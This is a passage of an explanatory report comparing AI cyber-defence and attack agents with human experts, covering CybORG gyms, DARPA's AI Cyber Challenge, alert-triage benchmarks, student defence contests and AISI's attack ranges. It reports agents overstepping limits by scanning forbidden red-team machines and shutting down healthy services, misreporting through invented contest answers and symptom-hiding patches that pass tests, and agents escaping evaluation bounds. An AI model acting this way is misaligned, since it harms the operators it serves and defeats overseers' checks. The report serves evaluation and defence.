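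A search found no study in which professional defenders and a gym-trained agent played the same defence game. The claim that these agents choose defensive actions as well as experts do therefore remains untested, even inside the gym. Most of the tools for a test already exist, since people can play in CybORG through a web page and several trained defenders are free to download. Researchers would still have to give the professionals and the agent the same network and actions, let the professionals practise properly, and include attackers new to both.

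### Language models in the same gym

Language models can also play as blue agents in CybORG. Castro and colleagues compared them with gym-trained agents in CAGE 4, testing a team of each against the same five versions of the red agent. The language-model team had five agents, all using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The gym-trained team consisted of KEEP agents, retrained so that they could exchange messages. The language-model team scored −2,547 on average and the KEEP team −493. Against an attacker that concentrated on disrupting systems, the language-model team did worse than having no defenders.

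The difference is large, but each result came from only two episodes, and the set-up put the language models at a disadvantage. Castro and colleagues wanted to see how the models would behave in a realistic incident, so they didn't tell the models how the game was scored. They did warn that restoring a host disrupts its users, and the agent whose choices they studied in detail avoided restoring hosts. At each step, a model received the current alerts and the result of its last action, but no other record of earlier steps. It couldn't combine alerts from different steps, which is often how a defender can tell that a host is infected.

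The prompt also gave the models no way to wait. Castro and colleagues grouped 499 decisions by one language-model agent according to the reason it gave. Rice and colleagues point out that in one group of 101 decisions, the typical reason was that a decoy was still being set up, but the agent ordered an analysis anyway. The simulator discards such orders, so up to a fifth of this agent's decisions may have had no effect.

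Castro and colleagues also tested a mixed team of one language-model agent and four KEEP agents. In that team, o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, scored better than GPT-4o-mini but took longer. The result is good evidence that small models from early 2025, used without memory or practice, defended poorly in CAGE 4. All the models in the study are now far behind the leading ones, and a current model that knew the scoring rules and could keep notes might do much better.

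Language models were also about 100 times slower than KEEP. This matters less on a real network than in a gym, because the slower team still needed less than two seconds per decision, and a human analyst takes minutes. But it would make millions of practice steps very slow. Some researchers therefore use a language model only to help a small neural network learn. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025), a language model's advice gave a PPO agent a better starting policy in CAGE 2 and helped it learn faster. The language model took about 3.7 seconds to answer, while the PPO agent chose an action in milliseconds. *Ask the Expert* reduces the total delay by consulting its language model only once every ten batches of practice.

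## Language-model agents doing defensive work on real systems

On real systems, language models can read source code, search logs and type commands, much as a human defender does, whereas in CAGE 4 they had to pick from a simulator's list of moves. Researchers and companies have tried them at repairing software flaws, investigating alerts and defending live networks. They have done best with software, where they have found flaws that human experts had missed. In live defence, they have finished in the middle of the rankings against strong student teams. Nearly all of these agents are general models given tools and instructions, so we can't tell from their results how much reinforcement learning on defensive work would add.

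### Finding and repairing flaws in code

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year contest for programs that find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the systems' code and the contest's records in *SoK*. Several of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.

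For each task, the organisers sent a program or a recent change to one, usually with planted flaws. A system first looked for an input that made the program crash or misbehave, which proved that a flaw was real, and then wrote a patch. The organisers tested patches against the crashing inputs from all the teams, so a patch that blocked only one of those inputs could fail. A patch earned 3 to 6 points and a crashing input earned 1 or 2, with more points for faster submissions.

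According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. Some of that improvement probably came from easier conditions in the final, because the semifinal systems ran in a tightly restricted environment and got credit for a patch only if they had also found the flaw.

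DARPA gives the cost as about $152 per task. Trail of Bits, the company that came second, shows in its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* that this covers any successful submission, not just a patch but also a crashing input or a judgement on somebody else's bug report. The presentation puts total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models, which is about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws. A single system would cost less per flaw, because the seven teams often worked on the same ones.

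The planted flaws varied a lot in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of varied inputs, could find 34 of the 63 under laboratory conditions. The contest systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, which they credit mostly to language models' ability to work out from the code what kind of input would reach the flaw. Reliability mattered at least as much for the rankings. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4, largely because the systems in second and third place stopped working partway through.

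#### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

Patching has the clearest automatic check of success of any defensive job, but the check is quite poor. Zhang and colleagues gave the crashing inputs to two simple patching agents, both running Anthropic's early-2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two reviewers then read the patches that had compiled, stopped the crash and passed the program's own tests. They rejected 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, and 26 of 57 from a small agent specialised in patching.

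Some rejected patches hid the symptom, for example by limiting how many times an endless loop could run instead of fixing the cause. Another patch stopped a crash but made an image program produce the wrong colours along edges. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to pass these checks would get full reward for many bad patches.

The best contest systems were more accurate. 84 percent of Team Atlanta's patches and 79 percent of Trail of Bits' were correct, compared with 32 and 23 percent for two other finalists. The more accurate systems tended to add their own checks, such as fuzzing the patched program for a few minutes or having a language model review the patch.

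Most teams prompted commercial models. Two teams fine-tuned open models, and only one used its model in the final. Zhang and colleagues explain that fine-tuning looked expensive and uncertain compared with prompting a leading model.

#### Flaws that nobody planted

The systems also found real flaws in the contest's software. DARPA initially reported 18 flaws and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws, 12 of which the teams had patched. Cybersecurity Dive reported that in a follow-up programme that ended in March 2026, the finalists found 83 more in over 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite.

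General models are now doing similar work for governments. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, describes Project DROMOS, in which the British government used frontier AI to look for weaknesses in its own networks. It began as a four-week pilot, then expanded to live systems and found "hundreds of potential security issues", some of them critical. Martin doesn't say how many were false alarms. He also quotes the NCSC's chief executive as saying that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month and that AI is speeding up such work. That figure doesn't separate AI's work from people's.

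Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used frontier models to search its own cloud systems for configuration mistakes. The methods that took its staff more work gave clearer and more useful results.

No human team attempted the contest's tasks under the same conditions. DARPA's Kathleen Fisher calls the systems "super cheap" compared with a person's time, but that is her judgement rather than a measurement. The discovery of real flaws is better evidence of expert-level ability. Specialists have examined Linux and SQLite for years, so finding new flaws in them is expert-level work, even if we can't say how long a specialist would have taken. The evidence for patching is weaker because many patches that look right are wrong.

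### Investigating alerts and incidents

An investigating agent has to decide whether an alert is real or work out what an intruder did. Several recent benchmarks test this with realistic logs, but they differ in how much of the analyst's job they cover.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* introduced ALERT-BENCH, one of the most realistic benchmarks for defensive agents, in October 2026. Each case starts with a single alert from a detector. The agent searches for evidence in a working log system of the kind analysts use, then either closes the alert or escalates it. The logs come from datasets in which researchers have already marked the attacks, so the agent's decision can be checked against a known answer.

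In ExCyTIn-Bench, the agent instead has to answer questions about an incident by finding the right logs. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) introduced SIABench, which has 25 incidents with 229 questions and a separate set of 135 alerts, some of them false. Security professionals advised on the incidents, and the 11 models tested were all general models using the same set of tools. For the alerts, the agent receives a selected recording of network traffic, so it doesn't have to do much of the searching that analysts do.

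A good score on any of these benchmarks may not mean much in a real security operations centre, because the usefulness of an agent's decisions depends on how many of the alerts are real. Suppose an agent judges 95 percent of real alerts and 95 percent of false ones correctly. If a share $q$ of all alerts is real, the share of its escalations that are real is

$$\frac{0.95\,q}{0.95\,q + 0.05\,(1-q)}.$$

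*CORTEX* (2025) cites industry reports that 40 to 45 percent of alerts are false. At 45 percent, $q$ is 0.55 and about 96 percent of the agent's escalations are worth an analyst's time. But other centres find that hardly any alerts are real compromises. If $q$ is 0.005, only about 9 percent of the same agent's escalations are right. An agent that closed every alert would then be right 99.5 percent of the time but miss every attack, so a benchmark needs to report missed attacks and false escalations separately.

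The CORTEX system is designed to improve these decisions by dividing the work among several agents. One agent chooses the steps of the investigation, others collect evidence from logs and threat reports, and another weighs the evidence and decides. Its designers also released a dataset of investigations from working security centres, covering more than ten scenarios, which developers could use for both training and testing.

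Some evidence suggests that skills learned elsewhere don't transfer fully to defensive work. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier defensive benchmarks on which models trained to reason improved less than they had in mathematics and coding. Those benchmarks predate the current models, so the gap may have narrowed.

A brief search found no test in which experienced analysts worked through the same cases as the agents. The closest is Banstola and colleagues' study, in which analysts reused most of the assistant's work but decided each case themselves. If analysts also took a benchmark like ALERT-BENCH, the results could show whether a model's decisions are as good as theirs.

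### Student competitions against human attackers

In the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), teams of American students defend identical networks against professional hackers. They must keep services running and complete business tasks that arrive throughout the event. Anthropic has several times entered teams of agents running its Claude models.

| Contest | Place of the AI team | Differences in conditions |
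|---|---|---|
| Western qualifier, February 2025 | 10th of 28 | The attackers went easier on it than on the students |
| Western regional, March 2025 | 6th of 9 | It had no physical devices to defend |
| Western regional, March 2026 | 5th of 9 | It had no physical devices to defend, and the students had some access to Claude |
| National final, April 2026 | 7th of 11 | It had up to 32 agents, while each student team had eight people |

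Anthropic reports that in 2025 its agents kept services running through attacks that did more damage to the students' services. But they also failed in strange ways. They could never use one server because it showed an animated aquarium, drawn in text characters, to anyone who logged in. The animation filled the model's context, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. A fresh copy of Claude then took over the job from an automatic summary, with no record of trying to log in. In the qualifier, the agents eventually drifted into what Anthropic calls "quasi-philosophical rumination".

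*Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (qweary, 2026) describes an AI team of 30 to 40 agents at the 2026 regional. The writer was on the red team and had built an AI attack tool for the event. The AI team kept fewer services running than most of the student teams. The writer estimates that it answered more business tasks than all the other teams combined, but the organisers judged more than half of its answers nonsensical, invented or incomplete.

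The agents also printed a message to the red team boasting that they had found its control server, but the address was wrong. The red team wrote back that Claude should look more closely at its own services. Soon afterwards, while recovering from an attack on their router, the agents began shutting down healthy services in search of intruders. The red-team member thinks the reply caused this, which is plausible but hard to prove. The agents later scanned the red team's machines, which the rules forbid, and the organisers had to intervene. A company would have good reason to worry about both mistakes, since the first could take down its own services and the second could involve it in an attack on somebody else's computers.

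Ten student teams, each the winner of a regional contest, competed in the national final. The agents beat four of them and lost to six. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) says that AI can't yet match the country's most promising computer science students, which is true only of the six teams that beat the agents. Two red-team members who specialised in attacking the AI team also used Claude, and left it working unattended while they went out for lunch.

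These placings are good evidence that a general model with tools can compete with talented students for two days, but not of expert-level defence, because no team of working professionals took part as defenders. Progress between 2025 and 2026 is hard to measure because the conditions differed.

### Agents on both sides

Tests of attacking agents often use networks that nobody is defending, as AISI's do. Two studies put language-model attackers and defenders on the same machines. Alias Robotics took part in both studies and develops the agent software they used.

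In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one agent to attack and one to defend, and all four agents ran on the general-purpose model Claude Sonnet 4. The defenders had full control of their machines, while the attackers started with only an address.

In 54 percent of the 46 team entries, defenders patched at least one flaw, and in 28 percent, attackers broke in. But the defenders often damaged their own machines, for example by changing login settings that had nothing to do with the flaw. They patched a flaw and kept all services running in only 24 percent of entries, and in 15 percent they did so without any break-in. Eight of the 11 matches that had a winner were decided by which team kept its services running better. People sometimes had to redirect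 the agents.

The data are too limited to support Balassone and colleagues' conclusion that attack and defence were close to equal under the stricter definitions of success. When defenders had to keep services running, the gap between the two success rates could have been anywhere from 14 percentage points in favour of defence to 22 in favour of attack. The rates also describe different tasks, and a longer match might have helped the attackers more than the defenders.

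Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used larger networks and a newer general model, Claude Opus 4.6, as the attacker. They tested Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini, a smaller model specialised in security, as defenders. The table gives the number of hidden strings recovered on the first two networks and the number of hosts fully taken over on the others. The results for the first two networks are for a single defender with full control of every machine.

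| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hosts | 6 of 6 strings | 0 | 0 |
| 30 hosts | 20 of 30 strings | 0 | 0 |
| Company network | 11 of 13 hosts in 4 hours | 6 of 13 in 12 hours | 11 of 13 in 5 hours |
| Two linked organisations | 16 hosts in about 48 hours | 0 of 15 in 7 hours | 0 of 15 in 5 hours |

The zeros on the 30-host network are less impressive than they look because the defenders set the firewalls to refuse all connections, which made every server unreachable to legitimate users as well as attackers. The test didn't penalise this, but a blue agent that did the same in Kunz and colleagues' gym would have lost 5,000 points.

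The result for the two linked organisations is also hard to interpret. Without a defender, the attacker took about 48 hours over five sessions to take over the whole network, and its sessions of 4 to 11 hours captured only three to eight hosts. The defended sessions lasted 5 and 7 hours, so some of the difference may be due to time. The smaller model also put its firewall rules on the wrong machine and still lost nothing, because the network already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts. Opus 4.6 did help there, detecting the attack within 32 minutes and containing it 16 minutes later.

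On the company network, Opus 4.6 changed the passwords for all user accounts, which roughly tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of hosts it took over from 11 to 6. But Opus 4.6 left the default passwords on the monitoring system, whose logs contained the new user passwords, and the attacker found them. The smaller model noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6, but it never changed the user passwords. After four hours it locked itself out of its own machine.

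The defenders had administrator passwords, a map of the network and a 30-minute head start, advantages that a real security team would partly share. On the company network and the two linked organisations, each defender faced the attacker only once, so we can't tell how often the same agents would win. No human defended any of the networks.

In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) tested a more restricted kind of defender. Their language models could request only approved actions, and the surrounding software rejected any request in the wrong format. In 18 trials on a small company network, the defenders contained an attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware 13 times. Four trials failed because the model's report broke the format rules, and one failed because the model chose not to act. Such restrictions can stop an agent from shutting down the wrong server, but they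 also leave the attack running when a request is badly formatted.

DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that a US Army task force has "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team made of agents, with roles such as network analyst. The student contests lack a comparison with professional defenders. The Army could provide one by having the agent team and one of its human teams defend copies of the same network against the same attackers.

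## Attack agents on cyber ranges, measured against estimated expert time

Checking whether an attacking agent has taken over its target is easy, but comparing the agent with a human expert is harder. Britain's AISI has language-model agents attack simulated company networks, and for some networks it estimates how long an expert would need. In April 2026 the best agent completed the attack on a small, weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts. In November a newer agent broke into a hardened network in all 12 attempts. This is very fast progress on bounded tasks, but no security team was guarding either network, and we found no estimate of how long an expert would need for the harder one.

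### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI used to rely on capture-the-flag puzzles. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that they are too simple and unrealistic for testing advanced models and poorly represent the monitoring a real attacker has to avoid. Models have also become very good at them. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could solve its expert-level puzzles, which call for roughly ten or more years' experience, before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73 percent of the time.

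On a range, the agent has to chain many steps together. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a range called The Last Ones, with about 20 hosts in four subnets. The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, along a route the designers planted. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. That is a small job by professional standards, since the penetration testers Happe and Cito interviewed said an internal network test takes one or two people 7 to 10 days.

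Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and for a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. The last column of the table shows the true success rates compatible with each result, given the number of attempts.

| Agent | Range | Attempts completed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
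| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The intervals are wide because ten attempts is a small sample. An agent with a true success rate of 7 percent would complete three or more of ten attempts in about one test out of 40, and an agent with a true rate of 65 percent would complete three or fewer about as rarely. The improvement from 3 to 6 completions could also be luck. If both checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear more than a third of the time.

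Average progress through the range is a somewhat better comparison because it also counts attempts that completed most of the steps. The earlier Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16.

A long attack also turns small differences in skill into large differences in completion. As a rough model, suppose an agent has the same chance $s$ of eventually getting past each step, however many tries it makes. Its chance of finishing all 32 is

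$$P(\text{finish}) = s^{32}.$$

It finishes about 3 percent of the time with $s = 0.90$, about 30 percent with $s = 0.963$, and about 60 percent with $s = 0.984$. Real steps differ in difficulty, but this arithmetic helps explain how models can go from never finishing a range to finishing it regularly within months.

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. The earlier Mythos Preview never completed it, but AISI warns that this doesn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The later checkpoint was the first model to complete the simulation.

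Neither range had active defenders or the defensive software that companies often run, and the agents lost nothing by setting off alarms. A human professional who had to stay unnoticed would be doing a harder job than the one AISI scored. The agents could also afford to fail. An agent that succeeds 30 percent of the time will succeed at least once in five independent attempts with probability

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83,$$

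so even the April result would be worrying on a network where nobody notices the failures. On a monitored network, the first failed attempt might be the last.

### How AISI estimates a cyber time horizon

AISI had only two ranges in spring 2026, too few to show a trend. It measures the pace of progress with shorter tasks instead, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a single program. The result is a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, where length means the time a human expert would take. AISI estimates it like this:

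1. Each task gets a length. For over a third of the tasks, AISI timed human experts, and for the others it relies on experts' estimates.
2. The model attempts the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens for each. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and the limit covers what the model reads as well as what it writes.
3. From the success rates on tasks of different lengths, AISI works out the length at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time.
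4. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date, which gives a doubling time.

A common way to do the third step is to fit a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here $t$ is the expert's time, $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $k$ sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 64 minutes and $k$ is 1, the model succeeds on 80 percent of 16-minute tasks. AISI estimates the same 80 percent horizon, 16 minutes, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025. The estimate applies to tasks like those in AISI's collection, so it doesn't mean the model could do any 16 minutes of an expert's work.

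In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. Going from 16 minutes to 8 hours takes nearly five doublings, or 23 months at the faster rate. Yet within a year of Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of 8 hours or more on every attempt. This comparison somewhat overstates the speed of progress because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest cyber model of its day, but the jump is too large for that to explain it.

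Mythos Preview did so well that AISI could no longer measure its horizon accurately. To find where a model's success rate drops to 80 percent, researchers need tasks on which it sometimes fails, and AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours. A model that solves every task could have a horizon of 15 hours or 150. AISI therefore couldn't tell whether the two models' results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

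The estimated doubling time of 4.7 months seems fairly robust. It stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any single model from before Mythos Preview. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks, imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months over a similar period. Because the two sets of tasks give similar results, the trend is less likely to be specific to AISI's tasks, but both methods depend on how long tasks take humans and would share any fault in that approach.

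### Larger token budgets

The limit of 2.5 million tokens keeps results comparable across models, but it also understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit. It also solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the limit, so its failures on that task came from having too few tokens rather than a lack of skill. Without a limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them.

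On the ranges, AISI set a limit 40 times as high, at 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached that limit, and AISI expects it would have got further with more tokens. Newer models benefit most from a larger budget, while older ones tend to stall. AISI notes that a stall alone doesn't show whether the agent lacked the security skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

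A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) at the time. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, cost $1.19 but did not get as far through The Last Ones as Sonnet 4.5. Twenty hours of a specialist's time would normally cost far more than any of these runs, though a fair comparison should include the cost of failed runs.

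A range score therefore depends on the model, its budget and its surrounding software, which AISI deliberately keeps simple. Scores can also be too high. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that stepped outside the bounds of a cyber evaluation, and any success gained by such cheating overstates their skill at the task.

### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy to be much harder than The Last Ones. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to compromise. AISI's designers tried to leave no way in, which answers the sceptics' complaint that practice targets are known to contain a flaw.

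*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate Windows domains for the company's offices, systems management and research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines run protective software. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The agent starts on a separate machine with no login details for the company's domains. It must gain administrative control of the research domain and prove this by recovering the administrator's password in scrambled form.

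AISI tested three general-purpose OpenAI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the model's release.

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
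| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which made the headlines, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

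Twelve successes in twelve runs are much more informative than three in ten. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were $p$, the chance of twelve successes in a row would be $p^{12}$. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

$$p = 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.78.$$

A success rate below about 78 percent would have produced such a perfect record less than one time in 20. For GPT-6 Astra, with 11 successes, the corresponding figure is 76 percent. But these figures apply only to further runs on Zero Energy. All 23 successful runs were against that network, so a single weakness in it could have helped them all, and the test samples only one hardened network.

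How the agents succeeded may matter more than how often they did. AISI gave them only the objective. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired the tools they needed, drawing on cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems. AISI had not seen anything like this on its earlier ranges, and gym-trained attackers can't do it. This ability is a large part of what separates the best human attackers from people who run other people's tools, so it is strong evidence of expert-level work on at least one network.

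Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports a gain over GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests on real software and hardware, so the improvement is not limited to AISI's range. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on challenges rated easy, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

### A head start and no opposition

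The agents had a better starting position than AISI intended. A misconfigured router on the range let them make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. In effect, they started with a foothold in the network, though they still had no passwords.

This weakens any claim that the models can break into a hardened company from the internet, since no run required it. It weakens the overall result much less, because intruders often get a foothold by tricking an employee, and security teams commonly plan for this. Real networks also contain configuration mistakes that their owners don't know about. The next version of Zero Energy will test starting outside and inside the network separately, which should show how much the mistake helped.

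A more serious limitation is that, although the protective software worked automatically, no person or AI investigated alerts, disconnected machines or changed passwords. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed, a security team would have had more than 15 hours to notice the attack. One defender in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' experiments greatly slowed its attacker by changing passwords. Zero Energy does not show whether the Astra models could avoid detection or recover from such countermeasures.

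Two other conditions also made the task easier. A Windows feature that protects stored login details was off, because it didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. The machines also lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, so they were at least two months out of date, although plenty of real companies are no better. The network was small, with no cloud services, no employees at work and none of the forgotten old systems that real companies accumulate, so the agents had less to explore but also fewer ways in. They had no internet access, while a human attacker could look things up.

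AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make them refuse such work. This was the right choice for measuring skill, since refusals would have hidden what the models can do. But AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on, so they aren't evidence that a member of the public could get the same help from the released version.

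According to Thesis9, AISI calls the result a floor and not a ceiling. This is true of the models' ability on this range, because better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the result. But it isn't a minimum for real networks, where a security team could push the success rate well below what AISI measured.

### The NCSC's response

In the NCSC's December response, Peter Haigh writes that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Zorz and Constantin report that the agency urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments and reconsider how resilient they are.

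The advice is sound even if one takes all of AISI's caveats seriously. The lack of defenders on Zero Energy should not reassure a business with no security team, because its own network is also unguarded and its systems are probably weaker. Organisations with good monitoring have more reason to wait for further evidence, but they too have probably assumed that a skilled attack on a hardened network needs scarce and expensive people, which is no longer a safe assumption when a typical run costs $168.

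OpenAI has reached a similar view of the risk and rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest rating under its own rules. A model qualifies if it can either find and develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. AISI's results support the rating for both models, mainly under the second condition. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and keeps a more permissive version for approved security professionals.

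Safeguards on closed models give defenders time, but perhaps not much. AISI found that recent open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. If that gap held, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between March and June 2027. AISI doesn't assume the gap will hold, since the open-weight models it tested matched closed ones from before the large jumps of 2026.

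### What an estimated human time can show

Some coverage of Zero Energy compared the model's five hours with the five months that AISI spent designing, building and securing the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares the time to build a test with the time to pass it. A useful comparison would need the time a human attacker takes, but a search found no estimate of that time for Zero Energy and no trial in which people attacked it. AISI calls the range significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say by how much, so any figure for an expert's time, such as 50 hours or 500, would be a guess.

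Where estimates of expert time exist, they are better for tracking progress than for comparing agents with people. If AISI's experts guessed twice the true time for every task, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time would be unaffected. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. For example, if the true time rose by only 74 percent whenever the estimated time doubled, a doubling time of 4.7 months in estimated hours would be about 5.9 months in true hours. Such errors are most likely among the longest tasks, for which AISI has only a few timed attempts by people. Even so, the estimates would have to be badly wrong for the true rate of progress to be slow.

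The estimate that an expert would need 20 hours to finish The Last Ones is weak evidence that an agent matches an expert, because it leaves out how often experts would succeed. An agent that finishes the range three times in ten is well below experts if nine in ten of them would finish it, however quickly the agent works. It might already be ahead if most experts would give up.

Human time is also a poor guide to how difficult a task will be for a model. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds to work out how a program functions, a task that AISI estimated might take an expert about 12 hours. That is about 70 times as fast, but the same ratio can't be assumed for all security work, since AISI finds that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly. Difficulty ratings can be a poor guide too, as GPT-6 Astra did better on Irregular's hard challenges than on its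 medium ones.

Estimates in hours also don't measure how the work is done. AISI's ranges reward only reaching the goal. If the 20-hour estimate includes time that experts would spend avoiding detection and damage, it makes the agents look too good. Otherwise, it describes an easier job than the one professionals do. AISI could compare the two directly by having several professional teams attack the next version of Zero Energy from the same starting points as the agents, with the same tools and no internet access, and recording how many succeed, how long they take and how many alerts they set off. Contests in which people and agents attack the same targets already provide some of these comparisons, though mostly on smaller tasks.

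## Attack agents against human professionals

AISI estimated that an expert would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. Some researchers and contest organisers have instead tested people and agents on the same targets. The best agents did better than most of the people, but the best people usually still came first. Almost all of these comparisons used models from 2025 or cheaper models from 2026, and a search found no comparison between professionals and the models that broke into Zero Energy.

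### Contests between teams

In November 2025 Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests and sells security training, held a 72-hour capture-the-flag contest called NeuroGrid. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 958 human-only teams with 120 AI-augmented teams on the same 36 challenges. People oversaw the agents on the AI-augmented teams, so the comparison is mostly between people who had agents and people who didn't. Their involvement varied. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes how 0ca came fifth among the AI entrants without solving anything by hand. 0ca launched the agents, noticed when they stopped, and encouraged them to try something new when they gave up.

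| Teams compared | AI-augmented solve rate, as a multiple of the human-only rate | AI-augmented speed, as a multiple of human-only speed |
|---|---|---|
| All active teams | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25 percent | 2.84 | – |
| Top 10 percent | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5 percent | 1.69 | 4.1 |

The figure of 3.2 is somewhat inflated. Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few teams solved. Suppose AI-augmented teams solve one challenge 40 percent of the time and another 4 percent, while human-only teams manage 20 and 1 percent. The average ratio is 3, but the AI-augmented teams solve only 2.1 times as many challenges. Other figures in the report allow a rough correction. Of the AI-augmented teams, 87 solved at least one challenge, and those 87 solved 27 percent of the challenges on average. For human-only teams, the figures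 were 441 teams and 16 percent. The ratio of the two overall solve rates is then

$$\frac{(87/120)\times 0.27}{(441/958)\times 0.16} \approx 2.7.$$

More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, and many of them may not have been seriously competing. Setting up an agent takes some effort, which probably deterred casual entrants from fielding AI teams. The comparison between top teams is therefore more informative, and among them the AI teams' advantage was mostly speed.

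The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI-augmented team solved 32. Every AI-augmented team failed the same three challenges. But there were eight times as many human-only teams, so they had many more chances to include an exceptional one. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the weaker AI-augmented teams were 12.5 percent slower than similar human-only teams, often because their agents got stuck in unproductive loops.

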